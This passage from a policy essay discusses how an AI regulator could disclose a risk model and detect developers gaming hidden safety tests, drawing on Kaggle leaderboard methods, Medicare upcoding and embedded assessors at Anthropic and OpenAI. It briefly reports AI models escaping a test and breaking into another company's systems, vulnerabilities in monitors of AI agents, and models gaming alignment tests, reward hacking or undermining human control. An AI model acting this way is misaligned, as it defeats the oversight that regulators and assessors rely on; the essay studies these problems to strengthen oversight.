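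In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 conversations, so only about 80 may have been harmless. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 1%, a test with 80 harmless conversations would produce no false alarms about 45% of the time.

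That matters because real conversations about building a bomb are rare. If ten out of 10,000 nuclear conversations were worrying, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten of the worrying ones. In real use, the classifier flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East, which a second system then recognised as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

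The public has only the two partners' account of how well this works. It can't see the warning signs or the test conversations, and the company under examination built the classifier and ran it on the prompts. Still, the method could help a regulator that needs classified information for its reference model. An intelligence agency might estimate that between 100 and 400 people a year will attempt a certain attack, and let the regulator publish the range without the evidence. For a developer whose safeguards let 5% of attempts through, the small model would give an expected harm of $25 million to $100 million. If the limit were $50 million, outsiders would know that whether the developer passes depends on a secret number, and they could press for a second opinion on it.

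### Challenging the parts that stay secret

Governments could get that second opinion by giving outside experts security clearances and letting them examine the full model. In 2009, with support from groups representing the plant owners, outside reviewers checked two SPAR models, one for each main type of American reactor, against an industry standard. They found the models suitable for checking the owners' estimates and prompting questions, given the limits on the data available to the laboratory that built them. An international body could also review the model. The IMF (2016) assessed the Bank of England's stress testing, including its models and disclosure, and published its report.

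Cleared reviewers can tell the public that a model is sound, but often can't explain why in enough detail for others to check their reasoning. They may also hesitate to criticise a regulator that controls their future access. An AI regulator could reduce these problems by letting a separate body choose the reviewers and by promising to publish their conclusions with only the dangerous details removed.

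A secure reading room would admit more people. Visitors could read the documents and try different inputs on the regulator's computers, but not take copies away. Similarly, participants in NRC hearings can receive some sensitive documents under a protective order that limits their use. An academic could find an error in the reading room but might not be allowed to publish the calculation that proves it. People who can't travel or get permission would see nothing.

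Florida is less restrictive. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* lets private companies use the hurricane model for a fee that covers its running costs, so they can test how it behaves without having the source code. If an AI reference model were available in the same way, users could quickly work out a simple equation. For example, a user who doubles the number of attempts and sees the expected harm double has learned how that factor works. This is fine if the equation is public anyway, but the regulator shouldn't assume that hiding the code also hides the model.

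Regulators can also publish results for invented companies, as the Federal Reserve did for hypothetical loan portfolios. An AI regulator might show the expected harm for safeguards of several strengths. Readers could then check that the model gives similar results for similar cases. They still wouldn't know where the damage figure came from, and the regulator could choose examples that avoid the model's weaknesses.

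Delayed publication lets outsiders see the real material, but only after the decision. A regulator could publish its test requests when it stops using them, much as the NRC releases information about a nuclear plant's weakness once the weakness no longer applies. By then, a dangerous system may have been on sale for months. Old requests can also help developers prepare for new ones that resemble them. If people have already downloaded an AI model, information about its weaknesses may never be out of date, because the developer can't repair their copies.

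An appeal lets a developer seek a correction to its own result. People who did not build the model should review the appeal, as they did when Goldman Sachs successfully appealed its stress-test result. Florida separates the roles further. The state's hurricane model goes to a commission that sets standards for such models, according to the Florida Senate's text of the law. The modelling team's slides, Florida Public Flood Loss Model (2025), list versions that the commission accepted between 2007 and 2023. The commission reviews the method, while *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* leaves final decisions on rates to the state's insurance authorities.

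Hospitals, insurers and researchers should also be able to ask the independent body to review an assumption, so that it hears about errors that make AI look safer than it is. They would struggle to know what to ask about the secret parts of a model, so the regulator could publish a list of reported errors and how it dealt with them. The NRC's contractor already keeps such a log, including the suggestions it rejects, for users of the SPAR models rather than the public.

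### Why the order matters

A regulator can delay publishing a document, but it can't undo publication. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing one part of the model would either bring $10 million a year in benefits from corrections or cost $20 million a year through gaming. The regulator doesn't know which, and it will use the model for five years. If it releases the part immediately, it gains $50 million or loses $100 million. If it first runs a one-year trial that shows which case is true, it gains $40 million or loses nothing.

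With even odds, immediate release has an expected loss of $25 million and the trial has an expected gain of $20 million. Immediate release is better only if the regulator is more than about 91% sure that publication will help. The regulator may well be that sure about the basic equation, which is already familiar, but it could hardly be that sure about the test requests.

The trial is worth having only if the regulator learns from it, and the regulator would learn nothing about corrections or gaming if nobody outside saw the model for a year. It could instead show the part in question to a group of reviewers and a few developers, count the useful corrections and check whether those developers' scores improve more than their safeguards do. This still carries some risk, because a participating developer could keep what it learned after the trial ends.

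The regulator could sensibly start by publishing the equations, the shared parameter values, the scenario outlines and the proposed pass mark before the model affects any decision. Outsiders could then correct the worst errors while they are still easy to fix. After the first assessments, the regulator could add verdicts, invented examples and the reviewers' conclusions. It could release old test requests once it had checked that they reveal little about the new ones. The detailed steps of a biological attack might never become safe to publish.

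The NRC's response to the attacks of September 2001 shows how secrecy can spread too far. Richards (2004), in *Guidance on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*, explained that staff had read new security guidance as covering risk models and their results. He told them to release information if they were unsure whether release would do more good than harm. Two months later the Commission ordered staff to apply a stricter standard and withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. That October, Reyes still proposed releasing most of the risk analyses, because attackers could find similar information elsewhere.

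The same proposal made incoming documents on fire protection secret until somebody asked for them, even though Reyes expected most of them to be harmless. People can't easily ask for a document they don't know exists. Staff also have little reason to reopen an old decision, since they will be blamed if a release goes wrong, while nobody will notice an error that stays hidden.

Keeping the risk model secret gives large developers an advantage. A large developer that submits many systems can work out much of the model from its results, and it can hire people who used to run the model. A new company, a university or a victims' group can do neither. The advantage grows the longer the model stays secret, so the regulator should set an expiry date for the secrecy of each part. It would publish the part on that date unless a body outside the modelling team agreed to an extension and publicly explained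 why.

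## Making gaming harder and detecting it

A regulator can publish its equations, shared parameter values and pass mark and still make gaming difficult, mainly with a held-out test, a set of items that developers never see. The items should cover every type of attack in the reference model, in roughly the proportions attackers use them.

Secret tests need to include the types of attempt that the published tests leave out. The developer in the example tuned its safeguards to published tests that covered 40% of attempts. If the secret requests were only of those types, its failure rate would still be about 1%. If they were of all types, the rate would be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. The regulator would then calculate the true expected harm of $64 million, and the developer would fail.

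A regulator cannot test for an attack nobody has thought of, but it can ask security researchers to write hidden items without first seeing the published ones, and add methods attackers used in recent incidents.

The regulator also has to replace hidden items regularly, because they leak. For instance, if the developer runs the system on its own servers, the testers' requests end up in its logs. Suppose, using invented figures, that in each round of testing developers learn 10% of the items they don't already know, and the regulator can't tell which. Without replacement, they would know about 41% of the test after five rounds. If the regulator replaced a random fifth of the items after each round, the share they know would eventually settle at about 29%. If it replaced half, the share would settle at about 9%. Running the tests on the regulator's own computers would slow the leak, but the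 developer would then have to trust the regulator with the system's weights.

### How scores reveal a secret test

Developers can also learn about a secret test from their scores, without seeing any of its requests. Suppose a system fails 50 of 500 secret requests. The developer adds a filter that blocks only requests about power stations, and the number of failures drops to 46. The developer now knows that the test contains four such requests that used to get through. After twenty experiments like this, it knows which topics affect its score and can relax its filters on the others.

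A participant can raise its score even with random guesses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a team can submit many random lists of answers, keep those that are right more than half the time, and combine them by taking the majority answer to each question. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining the lists adds up these small advantages. With 500 questions and 100 random lists, the combined list would score about 60% on the test but 50% on new questions.

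Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if:

new error rate < best reported error rate − margin

If a submission beats the participant's best score by more than a set margin, the scoring system shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a developer's best reported failure rate is 8%. If a new version scores 7.6%, the developer still sees 8% and can't tell whether its latest change helped. If the new version scores 6.7%, the developer sees 7%.

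Under ordinary scoring, the error from repeated submissions can grow with the square root of their number, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 could make it ten times as large. The proven upper limit on the Ladder's error grows by less than 50% over the same range. In a simulated attack on a test with 4,000 answers, ordinary scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed at about the level expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed, so honest participants would lose little.

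The mathematical guarantee is too weak for a small safety test, however. The limit on the error is roughly the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. For ten submissions and 500 items, that is about 17 percentage points, which is far too large when the pass mark is 5%. This is a worst case, and the Ladder did far better in the experiments. A regulator would still need to limit how often each developer can submit, and should count all of a company's products and subsidiaries as one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses.

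*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes the reusable holdout, a method that suits a regulator with both public and hidden tests. It compares a system's results on the two sets. If they differ by no more than a threshold, the developer is told only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer gets its hidden-test score with random noise added, so it can't trace small changes to particular items. For example, a developer that fails 1% of public items and 1.5% of hidden ones would learn almost nothing about the hidden set, but if it failed 6.4% of the hidden items, it would learn that it has a problem.

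Dwork and colleagues proved that this method can answer a very large number of questions accurately, as long as large differences don't occur too often. The limit on how many can occur depends on the size of the hidden set, and a regulator that reached it would need new items. The proof also assumes that both sets come from the same population. If the hidden set covers more types of attack than the public one, even an honest developer could trigger the warning.

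Both methods should limit what a developer learns, but not what the regulator learns. The Ladder repeats the old best score even when a new version is worse, which is harmless in a competition but could let a dangerous system through if the regulator relied on the reported score. The regulator could avoid this by using one hidden set of test items for feedback and a fresh set for the verdict. Kaggle did this in the competition that Blum and Hardt studied, using 3,600 items for the scores that teams saw during the competition and another 8,400 for the final ranking.

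### What secrecy costs the test

Holding back test items for later leaves the regulator with fewer to use now, which makes its results less precise. If a system's true failure rate is 5%, a test of 1,000 items will typically miss that rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and a test of 500 by about one point. The error is larger for each type of attack. If the 500 items were split evenly among ten types, the regulator would expect two or three failures per type, with a typical error of about three points. It could judge how well the safeguards worked overall, but couldn't tell which types of attack they were weak against.

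Replacing items makes results harder to compare over time. If a developer's failure rate rises from 4% to 6%, its safeguards may have weakened or the new items may be harder. The regulator can tell which by running last year's system on this year's items. If the old system now fails 7% of them, the items became harder and the new system is an improvement. This requires the developer to keep the old system, with its filters, in working order.

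Developers also can't challenge errors in a test they haven't seen. OpenAI found the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. Suppose 3% of a regulator's hidden requests are actually harmless, and a system rightly answers them. If the system's true failure rate is 4%, it would score nearly 7% and fail. The regulator could let the developer of a failing system inspect the 35 or so requests that got through and challenge any it thinks are harmless, with an independent reviewer deciding. The regulator would then have to replace those requests, but wrongly blocking a system would usually be worse than having to write 35 new ones.

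### Test dates, margins and a second risk model

Unannounced tests are the main defence against a developer that tightens its filters only for the week of testing. The Federal Reserve similarly does not disclose which day it will use to test trading positions. If a developer's filters are weak for the other 51 weeks of the year, a test on a random day would catch this 51 times out of 52.

The testers should use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognises their accounts can apply stricter filters to them. They would need the developer's agreement in advance, since its terms of service normally forbid harmful requests. They also need several accounts, because account checks might get one banned after the first few requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes unannounced assessments among the options for examining companies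 from the inside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also avoids tying assessments to release dates in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines companies rather than single models and is designed to be repeated periodically.

A safety margin makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. The regulator could set the limit at a 5% failure rate but pass a system only if it fails no more than 4% of 500 hidden items. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule.

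| True failure rate | Must fail no more than 5% of items | Must fail no more than 4% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (safe enough) | 89% | 56% |
| 6% (too risky) | 20% | 3% |

The margin stops most of the unsafe systems that would otherwise pass by chance, but it also fails nearly half of systems with a true rate of 4%. A developer that wanted a 90% chance of passing would have to reduce its true rate to about 3%. More test items would reduce this drawback. A margin does little against tuning, because a developer that has cut its score on published tests to 1% will pass with or without it.

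The regulator should also require each developer to keep its own risk model and explain where it differs from the reference model. To discourage copying, developers could submit their estimates for each factor before seeing the regulator's result. If the regulator assumes 200 misuse attempts a year, a developer that assumes 80 or 500 would have to give its evidence.

A duty to report weaknesses will fail if developers lose their pass for reporting one. The regulator could instead give a developer that comes forward a few months to fix the weakness, with temporary restrictions if the danger is serious. It could penalize a developer if the regulator's testers find a weakness that the developer knew about and hid. It could also publicly credit developers for finding errors in the reference model that make AI look too safe.

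### Measuring a gap between public and hidden scores

Suppose the tuned system fails 5 of 500 public items, or 1%, and 32 of 500 held-out items, or 6.4%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap of 5.4 percentage points, the regulator compares it with the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. With p for each failure rate and n for each number of items, the standard error is:

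√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.064 × 0.936/500) ≈ 0.0118

The gap is therefore about 4.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large only a few times in a million. With only 50 items in each set, the same failure rates would be less than 1.5 standard errors apart, a difference that often arises by chance.

A gap between a developer's scores on published and hidden items doesn't prove gaming, even if it's too large to be chance, because the hidden items might be harder. The regulator can prevent a systematic difference in difficulty by writing 1,000 items, choosing 500 at random to publish and hiding the rest. Any remaining difference in difficulty would be due to chance, which the standard error already allows for.

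A random split between published and hidden items would expose a developer that had memorised particular requests, but not one that had tuned its safeguards to the published types of attack, because the hidden items would be of the same types. To catch that tuning, the regulator has to hide whole types of attack. Those types might be harder to block anyway, so worse results on them wouldn't prove that the developer had tuned its safeguards to the published ones.

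An older system can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the developer finished its previous system before the tests were public, and that system fails 10% of both sets. The two sets are then about equally hard for it, so something other than difficulty must explain the new gap. If the old system instead fails 10% of the public items and 14% of the hidden ones, most of the gap was there before publication.

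Including the old system makes the comparison less precise, because its results also contain chance errors. If it fails 10% of both sets of 500, the gap grows by only about 2.4 standard errors, a change that chance would produce about once in 60 times. Running both systems on the same items reduces this uncertainty, because items hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Blum and Hardt compared competition entries item by item for the same reason.

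They also found that entries in the Kaggle competition tended to have slightly higher errors on the public leaderboard than on the final one. To test whether chance could explain this gap, they split the final data randomly in half 20 times and recalculated the scores. The differences between halves were large enough that it could.

Looking for many gaps produces false alarms. If a regulator compares ten types of attack at each of ten developers, it should expect two or three suspicious gaps of more than two standard errors even if nobody has done anything wrong. It should demand stronger evidence when it makes more comparisons, or repeat the test on new items wherever it finds a gap.

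Even a large gap that survives these checks doesn't show intent. The developer might have made an honest repair that happened to work only on the published types of attack. Unless the regulator wants to punish the developer, it can act without establishing intent, because 6.4% is the better estimate of the system's failure rate either way.

### Other signs of gaming

Results that bunch just under a published limit suggest that developers are adjusting to it. Suppose 20 systems have expected harms between $40 million and $60 million, and the limit is $50 million. If the limit had no influence, about half the systems would fall on each side, and 17 or more would fall below it only about once in 800 times. But developers are supposed to improve systems that fail, so honest compliance also produces bunching. Retesting the systems just below the limit on new test items would help distinguish gaming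 from honest compliance.

A single result near a threshold is much weaker evidence of gaming. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic gamed its estimate, but a verdict this close to a threshold can depend on rounding, so a regulator should ask for the range as well as the central figure.

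Developers' own estimates may also converge on the regulator's. When the regulator updates its reference model, it may be able to tell whether developers are copying or really agree. If it raises the assumed number of attacks from 200 to 300, and every developer's estimate then rises by half though none has new evidence of its own, they are probably copying.

Real incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on tests, but successful attacks are too rare to be of much use. In the small model, the tuned system's official score implies one extra successful attack every 100 years, and its true failure rate implies one about every 16 years. A regulator can instead count attempts that get past the safeguards, whether or not the attacker succeeds. The official score implies two of these a year, but the true number is about 13, which would almost never happen by chance if the average were two.

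Comparing incidents with the model's predictions works only if someone notices the attempts at misuse. A developer that monitors its customers poorly will report fewer incidents and look safer, so the regulator also needs reports from victims, police and security firms. More incidents than predicted might also mean that the regulator underestimated the number of attackers. That is probably the reason if every developer exceeds its prediction, but if only one does, its safeguards are the more likely cause.

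### Medicare's inflated risk scores

Researchers have measured how American health insurers respond to a government risk formula. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, lets private insurers cover people through a programme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays an insurer more for sicker members, using a formula that turns their recorded diagnoses into a risk score. This adjustment gives insurers less reason to design plans that attract only healthy people, but it also rewards them for recording more diagnoses, a practice called upcoding.

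Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have under ordinary Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. The difference costs the public billions of dollars. According to UT Austin (2015), where Geruso worked, the insurers most integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned ones, had the highest scores. Insurers have more influence over what doctors write down when they belong to the same organisation, which would explain this. AI developers are in a similar position when they supply the evidence for their own risk estimates.

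Some of the extra diagnoses that raise scores may be of real illnesses that doctors in ordinary Medicare had no reason to record, but the government still pays more for people who are no sicker than before.

The researchers could measure the inflation because they could compare against ordinary Medicare, where the score mattered much less. An AI regulator would have to create its own comparison. For example, it could run its tests on research systems whose results have no consequences, or compare a developer's later test results with its private ones from before the reference model existed.

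Correcting inflated scores is difficult when firms inflate by different amounts. If a government cut every insurer's scores by 10%, the scores of an insurer that had inflated them by 16% would still be about 4% too high, those of one that had inflated them by 6% would be about 5% too low, and those of an honest insurer would be 10% too low. A flat correction gives the honest firm a new reason to inflate. An AI regulator that doubled every developer's estimate to allow for gaming would cause the same problem.

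Geruso recommended giving less weight in the formula to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, although this loses some real information about who is ill. This advice is easier to follow for an AI reference model, because the regulator can base the failure rate on hidden items and use the public ones only for comparison and for developers to practice on.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

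Tests and statistics can show that a score is misleading, but often only people inside the company can see why. For example, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe two short trials that METR carried out before the current programmes began. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.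 The assessors couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

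Assessors with this kind of access could check for most causes of a misleading score. They could search the training data for published test items and close paraphrases, count how many versions the developer tested before submitting one, and compare its filter settings in the week of a test with those in other weeks. They could also ask the developer's analysts whether they had found dangers that the official estimate left out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model miss problems from earlier in development, when the developer is already using the model internally.

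The assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Among other things, they will examine whether training rewards such behaviour.

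Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to detecting gaming. It will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to transcripts of earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. None of the four is assigned to check safeguards against outside attackers for a government risk model.

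Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to employees matters for detecting gaming because a document may record which version the company chose but not why.

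The agreements limit publication in different ways. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Both organisations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

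Such limits can remove much of the important evidence from a report. METR's first report under the new arrangement at Anthropic was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors could freely give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and describe which ones mattered.

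An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker formal protection. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Assessors with deeper access get better evidence, but they also see more that they can't publish.

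Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a narrow right to redact. A government that relied on embedded assessors to check for gaming would need more than the public reports. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator could require a copy too. The regulator could then correct a misleading estimate even when the evidence has to stay secret, and publish the corrected result with the assessors' account of what they had to leave out.
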